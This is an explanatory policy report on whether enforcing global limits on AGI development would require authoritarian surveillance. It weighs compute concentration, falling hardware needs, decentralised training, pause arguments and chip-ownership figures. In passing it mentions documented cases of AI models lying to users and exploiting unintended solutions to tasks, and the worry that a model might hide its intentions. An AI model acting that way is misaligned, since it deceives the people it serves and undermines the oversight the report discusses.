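# Would global control of AGI development require authoritarian surveillance? Compute concentration, falling hardware needs and decentralised training

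## The claim, the counterargument and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Some researchers and company heads want governments to be able to slow or stop the development of such systems, mainly to allow time for safety work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) argues that learning to build each new level of AI safely takes time, and that even good safety work fails if the next level arrives before it is finished. Joe Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

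Critics of worldwide limits on AGI development argue that the limits would do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent, because only an authoritarian state could carry out the surveillance needed to enforce them. Defenders reply that advanced AI needs so many rare chips, in so few places, that inspectors could ignore nearly everyone. The critics answer that AI development will not always depend on so many rare chips in so few places.

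### The claim

The critics' case begins with the premise that control must be global. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the failure of one-country slowdowns as a game theory problem. A government that slows down alone gives up its lead and gains little safety, since a rival may still build the dangerous system. Every government can reason this way, so all of them may keep going even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

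The next premise is that global control must reach every capable builder. Most regulation works even if some people evade it. For example, a tax office that misses one taxpayer in fifty can still fund the state. But if a single AGI in the wrong hands could do irreversible harm or give its owner a decisive advantage, missing one builder may be enough to defeat the effort.

The critics conclude from this that finding all the builders requires authoritarian powers. The essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* objects to proposals for controlling the world's supply of computing power because people would call such a regime draconian in any other context. Whoever ran it would hold great power, partly because the controls would have to be so severe. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy went further, arguing that the controlling government would need the means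 to win nuclear wars against larger opponents, along with sensors and an AI system to sift suspicious data, and so "we need global government powerful enough to suppress any opposition". The reply accepted the general point as a risk but stopped short of endorsing some of the specifics. In the conversation transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, the investor Peter Thiel similarly said that "Global Compute Governance" sounded even worse to him than the AI dangers it was meant to address.

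A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others. josefely accepts that a unilateral slowdown fails, but surveys ways for only two governments, the American and the Chinese, to check on each other. "Global" may in practice mean the few countries able to build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). The step from "every capable builder" to "authoritarian powers" depends on how many capable builders there are, which the critics seldom state.

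### Compute and the reply from concentration

That number depends on compute, the computing power used to build or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is its total number of operations. If all eight billion people alive did one operation every second, they would need about 40 million years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

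AI chips are processors specialised for this work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years for the same run. Ten thousand of them, working together at full speed, would need about twelve days. Real clusters are slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another, which is also why developers put them close together in one building. Anyone who wants to train a frontier model within a reasonable time therefore needs a great deal of hardware, electricity and cooling.

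Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over a vast quantity of data. Inference is running the model to answer a question or carry out a task. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a company that serves millions of users runs many copies at once, so inference also takes a lot of compute in total. The difference matters for enforcement because a finished model is a file. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights and run it, and inspecting training sites will not remove those copies.

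Compute governance means regulating AI through chips and data centres. Its founding statement is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which has nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and elsewhere. *Computing Power* credits earlier work from 2018 with the idea, but it is the version later writers argue with. It starts from the inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and compute, together with the people who combine them. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects, and the paper attributes four properties to them that make control feasible.

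- **Detectable.** Large-scale training and deployment often take thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- **Excludable.** A government or supplier can keep a user from getting chips, which is much harder to do with a method or a file.
- **Quantifiable.** People can measure, report and verify amounts of computing power, so a rule can name a figure.
- **Made by a concentrated supply chain.** A few firms dominate key steps, among them chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuit patterns. The chain is also inelastic, so a newcomer cannot quickly add a second source.

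Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use these properties to see who is building what, influence who gets to build, and enforce rules. Their examples range from an international register of AI chips to hardware that would let a risky training run start only if several parties consented. They disagree among themselves about which of these mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

The reply to the critics is that if only a few large sites can train frontier AI, inspectors need to know about those sites and the chips that go into them, and can leave the rest of the population alone. Carlsmith likewise writes that heavy reliance on compute from one very specific supply chain gives efforts at restraint a significant source of leverage. The first guardrail that Sastry and colleagues recommend is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from control. They concede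 that this leaves gaps, since some specialised systems, for instance in military use, could be dangerous even with little compute.

The four properties are not equally reliable. Detectability, as the paper describes it, applies to thousands of chips in one place, not to twenty chips in a cupboard. Chip manufacture is concentrated however the chips are used, but this gives a government much less control over chips already sold than over new ones. Quantifiability refers to counting operations, which measures how much work a run took and is only a proxy for what the resulting model can do.

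### The counterargument

The counterargument starts from that last weakness. Algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods and data, lets developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, while better hardware makes each operation cheaper. In the earlier example, a run of 10^25 FLOP took twelve days on 10,000 chips. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold, 1,000 chips could finish in the same time. After another tenfold cut, 100 chips would be enough, or ten chips over four months. The tenfold cuts are only an illustration, but they show that a developer willing to wait can use fewer chips and so be harder to detect.

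Suppose the law sets a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which a rule applies, at 10^25. After two tenfold cuts in the compute needed, a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train can be matched in ability by one that takes 10^23, a hundredth of the threshold. If the regulator leaves the threshold where it is, the rule stops covering the models it was written for, but lowering it brings in university departments and small firms, then perhaps private individuals. Critics have this choice in mind when they say that control must either fail or spread to ordinary people.

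Decentralised training would make the problem worse. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several of its own sites, so an inspector still has one owner to visit. Decentralised training uses machines that many independent owners contribute over the internet, so there is no large building to inspect and possibly no responsible company. The explainer *What are the limitations of compute governance?* lists this as one way compute regulation could become ineffective, since new technology may allow more decentralised runs, and training is much harder to monitor outside large data centres. Whether such networks can train models near the frontier is an empirical question, and the overhead of moving data between distant machines makes it less likely.

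Carlsmith broadly favours building the capacity for restraint, but he identifies a problem with it. Governments can monitor access to chips more easily than they can monitor research into better algorithms. If that research continues during a halt, compute outside the agreement can produce more capable AI each year, at least for people with access to the latest methods. A regime that misses five per cent of the world's chips may therefore be safe at first and unsafe later, even if that share stays the same. Carlsmith thinks this could significantly limit how long an agreement lasts, especially between countries that do not trust each other.

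*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more actors can train a model of a given performance. The performance effect is that each actor can get more performance from the resources it already has. After the two tenfold cuts above, the owner of 100 chips can train a model that once required 10,000, and the owner of 10,000 can train one that would have required a million. Large investors may therefore stay ahead even as older models become cheaper to train, which supports the defenders' case.

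So both sides can be right about the hardware. Frontier AI can stay concentrated indefinitely, even as any fixed level of ability becomes available to more and more people. The two sides disagree about where the danger lies. Watching the leading companies may be enough if the aim is to slow them while safety research and defences catch up. But if the aim is to stop anyone anywhere from building AGI, the target is a fixed level of ability, which becomes harder to control as hardware requirements fall.

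### Six levels of monitoring

"Surveillance" can mean an auditor at a chip factory or a microphone in every home. The ordering below is this report's own and runs from the fewest people observed to the most.

| Level | Whom the authorities watch | What they would look at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip makers | Production, sales and deliveries of AI chips |
| 2 | Large data centres | The size, power use and workloads of big clusters |
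| 3 | Owners of small clusters | The chips and workloads of universities, start-ups and ordinary firms |
| 4 | AI researchers | Experiments, publications and shared code |
| 5 | Home computers and internet traffic | Private machines, and data passing between them that might belong to a training run |
| 6 | Everyone | The communications and conduct of the whole population |

The reply from concentration is that levels 1 and 2 are enough. Cheaper training pushes enforcement towards level 3, and decentralised training towards level 5. Level 4 fits the sequence least well. AI researchers are far fewer than the owners of home computers, but watching them means reading what they write and asking what they are working on, which many people would find harder to accept than a meter on a data centre. Level 4 is on the list because, as Carlsmith's point about algorithms implies, a state that wanted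 to stop algorithmic progress as well as large training runs would have to monitor ideas.

### Intrusive, authoritarian, or liable to slide

People who object to enforcement often merge three charges that call for different evidence.

One version of the claim is that enforcement would be intrusive, because outsiders would see premises, records and trade secrets that the owners would rather keep private. This is true of every serious proposal and of much ordinary regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. He cites the precedent of banking, where regulatory supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Few people regard bank supervision as tyranny. The parallel is loose, though, because Anthropic invited its evaluators in, whereas a treaty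 inspector may have to enter places where they are unwelcome.

A second charge is that enforcement would be authoritarian. Authoritarian here means that the people in charge answer to no court or legislature, have no fixed limits on their powers, and use those powers on the general population. Strict rules alone do not meet this definition. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, collects strict American proposals: a ban on AI systems improving themselves without human direction, continuous audits of the largest developers, and power for a state to order a dangerous model shut down. Kornbluh would write these duties into statute, have an expert agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission administer them, and let citizens sue to enforce them. These proposals assume a single country with working courts. A global regime would have to include governments that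 no independent court restrains, and it is much less clear who would act as judge.

The remaining charge is that a system could start out merely intrusive and gradually become authoritarian. Defenders of control also take this seriously. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy and the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposal, and Carlsmith worries that many versions of international restraint tend to centralise AI development in few hands. The charge concerns what officials would later do with powers they already held. Neither a well-drafted law nor a frightening scenario settles that, and the record of earlier controls is better evidence.

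The level of monitoring does not by itself determine whether it is authoritarian. A secret police force could inspect data centres and allow no appeal against its decisions, while a democracy could inspect small clusters under warrant. But higher levels leave less room for democratic limits such as warrants, because at level 5 or 6 the search by definition targets the general population.

### The position in December 2026

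Company leaders are now asking for limits themselves. In September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). On 30 November, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). They want to slow development rather than halt it. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), and Leicht complains that no one knows how pacing would work in practice (2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*). The US government opposes limits. On 19 November, President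 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he would resist "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, Associated Press, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*), although IANS reported that he also said the technology's "bad elements" need careful management (2026, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*). At the same talks, President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The two governments have agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and, according to AsiaOne, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither step limits what anyone may train, and no global agreement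 does so, though researchers have drafted proposals for one.

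## Arguments that control leads to tyranny, and the replies

Much of the imagery behind the fear that AI control would need total surveillance comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is mostly about other technologies. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck is why nobody has drawn one yet.

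### Easy nukes and the freedom tag

A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who in real life thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and tries to keep it secret. He cannot persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government that believed him could close the physics departments, but the dismissed researchers would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass and batteries instead, but people would hide some. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, and the authorities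 resort to paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot.

He draws a general hypothesis from this story. If technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or solve problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would wreck civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

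Threats of punishment do not deter the few people who would attack whatever the consequences for themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 in a population of eight billion. He suggests that dissuading half of them might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everybody, and in the worst cases a single attacker is enough.

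That leaves preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop anyone who begins preparing an attack. It also leaves global governance, since one country that refused to police its population would expose all the others. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy.

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the feed and may speak to the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors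 cover them. Bostrom supposes that the cost could fall to around US$140 per person a year, in which case monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He uses this assumed future price to suggest that expense may soon stop being the obstacle.

Bostrom describes the freedom tag without proposing it, and he "offers no judgment" on whether the arguments for such powers outweigh those against. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims that the hypothesis gives one more reason for stronger policing and governance. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to show that there was a better way. Even a system built in advance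 and kept switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because somebody could later switch it on. For the near term he suggests much narrower measures, such as tracking materials in biology laboratories and running background checks on the people who work there.

He is not entirely neutral, however. He warns that governments that wait for a clear danger may not have time to build the system, and he thinks a well-meant project begun in calm times might be safer than a hasty one begun in a crisis. He also notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could supply the global control, whether or not anyone considered its methods legitimate. Critics of AI control have reason to find that passage alarming.

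AI in 2026 does not closely resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. He puts a race to superintelligence in a different category, where a technology gives a few powerful actors an incentive to act dangerously. His remedy for that category is agreement between states. He doubts that watching citizens would help, and he thinks stronger domestic control could even make conflict between states worse. He also calls restricting materials "a great way" to reduce some threats, so long as the ingredients are not already everywhere. As long as frontier AI needs thousands of rare chips, those chips resemble enriched uranium. If ordinary computers became enough, they would resemble the glass and batteries in the easy nukes scenario, and the case for surveillance like the freedom tag would then apply to AI.

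Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted the premise that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance.

### The case against an indefinite pause

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI. According to *Pause For Thought*, a write-up on the blog Astral Codex Ten, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Some opponents think a worldwide pause would probably fail, and that if enforcement were strict enough for it to succeed, the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe. A regime could also be tyrannical and still fail, as in the ruined world Bostrom imagines, where the police execute people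 for owning batteries and bombs still go off.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, described in detail how a pause might end in tyranny. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, and put the chance of one at between 10 and 50 per cent. Such a pause could begin as a short one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to phase out every nuclear plant. Barnett expects AI to follow the same course by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions. Computing power would also build up during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and governments might keep extending the pause to avoid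 that.

The pause would last only if nearly every country took part, and Barnett thinks that probably means a world government. He compares the problem to that of tax havens, which survive because a country gains by becoming one, even though governments generally agree that they want to get rid of them. A country that broke an AI pause would have far more to gain, and Barnett thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

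Barnett argues that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require "a global police state", because training keeps getting cheaper. From an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he infers that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The brain runs on 12 watts, so the finished system might run on a consumer device. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the cost of making hardware by 1,000 per cent, to eleven times its old level, three and a half halvings would cancel the increase, which would take between seven and ten years at the historical rate. Better algorithms would shorten the time further, and they come largely from small experiments and shared papers. Barnett argues that stopping this work would take a police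 force able to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He quotes the freedom tag passage to show what a global police state might look like.

The argument is weakest on hardware prices. Chip makers improve their products because customers pay for better chips. A ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would shrink the market that funds these improvements, and a treaty could stop factories from moving to better processes. The price trend since 1945 is therefore a poor guide to prices under a ban. The part about algorithms is harder to answer, because people can improve algorithms without a factory.

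Barnett expects the harm to outlast the pause. He imagines a totalitarian culture persisting as political attitudes have in eastern Germany, where people are still substantially more likely than western Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. The example supports a lasting effect on attitudes but not permanent tyranny, because East Germany's government fell and its people now vote in free elections. Critics of global control would answer that East Germans had an alternative next door in West Germany, while a world government would have no neighbours.

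Barnett calls his conclusion uncertain, says he is undecided about a brief pause, and does not accuse pause advocates of wanting a police state. He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of that, because the arguments for catastrophe were abstract and GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent, documented cases of models lying to their users and exploiting unintended solutions to tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. These cases answer Barnett's complaint about abstraction, but showing that a catastrophe is imminent, as his condition requires, would take much stronger evidence than bad behaviour.

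Seven years after describing the freedom tag, Bostrom (2026) turned to AI directly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when superintelligence should arrive if only people now alive count. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Richer models, in which safety research lowers the risk over time, often favour a delay, usually a modest one.

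Those models assume that someone can choose the launch date. Bostrom then lists fourteen ways in which a real pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. One is that enforcement creates a strong control apparatus and "the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction". He discusses this risk in two sentences and does not estimate its probability.

Bostrom does say that the danger depends on who pauses. A leading developer that uses its own head start to work on safety needs no enforcers, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it raises the risk that insiders use AI to seize power. A tightly enforced international ban would stop development everywhere, so it is the most likely to become permanent, and its enforcers might drift towards global totalitarianism. If enforcement is loose, development continues in secret programmes and in the least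 cooperative states. Bostrom also mentions a more modest arrangement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that the biggest AI centres are idle. That needs only level 2 monitoring.

In *Full speed ahead* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom disclaims any overall verdict. In the preface to a forum copy, he warns that the paper leaves out other important factors, and in a comment on the LessWrong copy he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance.

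### Whether AI chips are like uranium

Defenders of control often point out that governments already restrict uranium without becoming tyrannies. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* rebuts this argument most directly. Its writer, who publishes as thedavidsj, played a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip export controls.

The writer argues that uranium in large quantities has two main uses, making bombs and making electricity. Once inspectors confirm that a plant produces only electricity, nobody needs to know what the electricity is used for. AI chips have no comparable point at which the dangerous use separates from the harmless ones. The same chips could train a forbidden model in the morning and screen drug candidates in the afternoon, and only the customer's program would differ. The writer therefore thinks that controlling the chips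 as strictly as some propose would intrude heavily on the privacy and freedom of everyone who uses them.

This argument would be weaker if a technical mechanism could identify or block only the excessively risky uses while keeping nearly all the others private. The writer spent many months looking for one and concluded that there was probably none. A specialist's failed search deserves weight, but it does not prove that no such mechanism can exist. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant checks on the chips, and would rely on inspectors with physical access until those are ready.

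The contrast with uranium is right about what chips can do, but it is less helpful for deciding whom inspectors would have to watch. Most people who use AI send requests to a company that owns the chips, so inspectors could enforce a rule about very large training runs without monitoring these users, much as an electricity supplier can notice a customer drawing enough power for a smelter without checking how other customers use theirs. Inspectors would have more difficulty distinguishing a large permitted job from a large forbidden one, because they could not do so by the amount of computing used.

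The writer worries more that setting up such a regime at a time of rapid democratic backsliding could let leaders lock in their power permanently, and that such a future might contain so much suffering that it would be worse than no future at all. The writer thinks draconian measures probably create significantly greater risks than they prevent, but offers no figures. The writer does support milder measures, including some export controls and know-your-customer rules, which make sellers check who is buying. The argument is therefore about how severe the controls should be, and is compatible with monitoring at levels 1 and 2, of the kind banks and exporters already face.

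### A ban made early

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, under the question *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they reply that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it, for instance against chemical weapons. They argue that forbidding one research programme would greatly affect the AI industry but change very little for a society that already lives with thousands of regulations. They see no reason why one more ban would produce totalitarianism when nuclear arms treaties did not. They add that the ban would apply to governments too, so no state would end up owning the technology it had taken from companies.

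This last point answers only part of the worry, because a government forbidden to build superintelligence still gains inspectors, chip registers and grounds for entering buildings, and the critics fear those powers too. The comparison with chemical weapons is also limited, because many ordinary firms already use AI, while few have any use for nerve gas.

Timing is the more important part of the reply. Yudkowsky and Soares say a ban "would not need to be particularly invasive" because cutting-edge AI still depends on so many specialised chips. They allow that people might do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if humanity permits further progress in chips and algorithms, so they want to forbid that progress now.

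Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Barnett that if AGI becomes cheap enough to build at home, preventing it will take measures that reach into homes. Barnett expects the cost to fall that far because he doubts that anyone can stop it, while Yudkowsky and Soares think governments can if they act soon. Which side is right depends on whether governments could halt research into better algorithms without becoming oppressive.

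Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, address that question. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research towards superintelligence. They write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they support it here because, on the trend they cite, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and so does the size of the chip cluster that inspectors must be able to find. If that trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

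Scher and colleagues therefore accept level 4 monitoring to avoid level 5. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, and they would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. But they expect that the ban may have to widen to include other approaches to AI if those begin to look capable of producing superintelligence. An agency that decides which ideas are too dangerous to explore, and revises the list as science advances, has a power that a chip inspector lacks. Monitoring so few people limits how many lives are disrupted, but does not by itself prevent abuse.

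### Tyranny without control

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, including the centralising of AI hardware, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. They reply that leaving AI alone "carries far greater authoritarianism risk". If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight and few ways for anyone to remove them. They argue that a halt would give societies time to design institutions to govern the technology.

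Scher and colleagues do not derive the figure of one to ten people, which is a judgement about how AI companies work. Their reply is also in some tension with their main argument. They think AI developers are not on course to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend. But a superintelligence makes its owners all-powerful only if it does what they want. The more confident someone is that it will not, the larger the share of the danger from an unregulated race they should assign to extinction rather than to dictatorship by the owners. Scher and colleagues can reasonably fear both outcomes, but the same superintelligence cannot produce both at once. However, a state could use AI that falls short of superintelligence for mass surveillance and propaganda without any breakthrough in alignment.

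They also suggest safeguards for the treaty itself, including control shared among several countries, narrowly drawn powers and openness about how officials use them. As precedent, they point to the US government, which already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This shows that a democracy can hold such powers and remain one. A critic could cite the same surveillance as an example of powers that expanded.

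*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) explains why AGI might endanger liberty with or without a treaty. It uses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan", and one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect anyone.

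Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. Governments now depend on large numbers of officials who use their own judgement, and AGI could automate those decisions. This might matter because an official can refuse an unjust order or quietly apply it leniently, and automation would remove that check on a ruler. AGI would also make surveillance more thorough. In the other direction, if powerful systems spread quickly among companies and private groups, the state could lose its authority over them.

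The prospect of despotism supports Scher and colleagues, because it means that building AGI could lead to tyranny, as preventing it could. The prospect of collapse instead lends support to Barnett's fear, because a state losing control of dangerous private technology has a strong motive to start watching everyone. Bullock and colleagues base their argument on theories of public administration and don't estimate how likely either outcome is. They recommend technical safeguards, meaningful human oversight and tools that protect privacy, none of which requires a halt to AI development.

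### A break-even calculation

A toy calculation shows what the two sides would need to know. Its numbers are inventions for illustration, except that the 10 per cent is close to what many experts give for the chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Scher and colleagues. Suppose that extinction risk is 10 per cent without control and 4 per cent with it. Control then removes 6 percentage points of extinction risk. Suppose it also adds some risk of permanent tyranny, and let w stand for how bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction. Control is worth having if

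extinction risk removed > w × tyranny risk added.

If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, w is 1 and control breaks even when it adds 6 percentage points of tyranny risk. If tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, w is 2 and control breaks even at 3 points. The table also covers a case in which tyranny is half as bad, and two in which the controls work only partly and leave extinction risk at 8 per cent.

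| Extinction risk with control | How bad tyranny is, compared with extinction | Added tyranny risk at which control breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Half as bad | 12 points |
| 4% | Equally bad | 6 points |
| 4% | Twice as bad | 3 points |
| 8% | Equally bad | 2 points |
| 8% | Twice as bad | 1 point |

"Added" means added to whatever risk of tyranny already exists. If an unregulated race carried a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny and a controlled world carried 8 per cent, the added risk would be 3 percentage points. Scher and colleagues believe the added risk is negative, in which case control reduces both dangers and no further calculation is needed. *Draconian measures* holds that the added risk is large and that w may well be above 1.

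Nobody has measured any of these inputs. The 10 per cent is a matter of opinion; in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Neither side gives a comparable figure for how far a treaty would cut the risk, how likely its enforcers would be to seize power, or how likely tyranny is if the race goes on. The value of w is a moral judgement that no measurement could settle. People will set it higher if they imagine a tyranny that uses AI to last for ever than if they expect tyrannies to fall eventually.

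The calculation also leaves out what people lose by waiting. Bostrom notes in the 2026 paper that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, and only people alive today count, a delay of about eight years would lead to as many deaths as the 6-point cut in extinction risk would prevent on average. Counting future generations reverses that conclusion, because extinction, unlike an eight-year delay, would prevent all of them from being born.

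The inputs also depend on each other. As training needs less hardware, controls on large sites remove less extinction risk, so the table's break-even point moves from 6 towards 2. Widening the controls to compensate increases the risk of tyranny.

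## Measurements of who holds the world's AI chips

The number of people a regime would have to watch depends on how many people own AI chips and how many sites hold them. Most of the published figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

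Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database adds up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing speed. Each of Google's TPUv7 chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from manufacturers' data sheets, so the unit is only a rough guide to how well a chip does a particular job.

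### Who owns the chips

Google has the most AI computing power, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Nearly 4 million of those come from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, less than any of the leading American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a newer company that rents out AI chips, has about 850,000 H100-equivalents, and that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has about 550,000.

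No one has fully listed the owners of the remaining chips, which make up roughly a sixth of the total, or more than 3 million H100-equivalents. These owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies and firms building national AI capacity in countries such as Canada and France. Some have large holdings, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Inspectors trying to cover all these owners would soon reach level 3, where they would visit the owners of small clusters.

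Ownership may spread a little in 2026. Nvidia told investors that customers outside the biggest five led the growth in its data-centre sales in the quarter ending in January. Anthropic, which has rented nearly all its computing power until now, has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs. Broadcom, the supplier, has spoken of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips by Epoch AI's conversion. Adding one large owner would make little difference to an inspector compared with adding many small ones.

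The total has also grown a lot since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, a tenth of what all chip makers combined had sold by the end of 2025.

### From sales figures to owners

Chip companies do not publish lists of their customers, so the researchers first work out total sales from revenue, average prices and whatever the companies disclose about volumes. They then divide the total among buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign because the two companies kept all of them through 2025, but Nvidia's are harder because it has so many customers.

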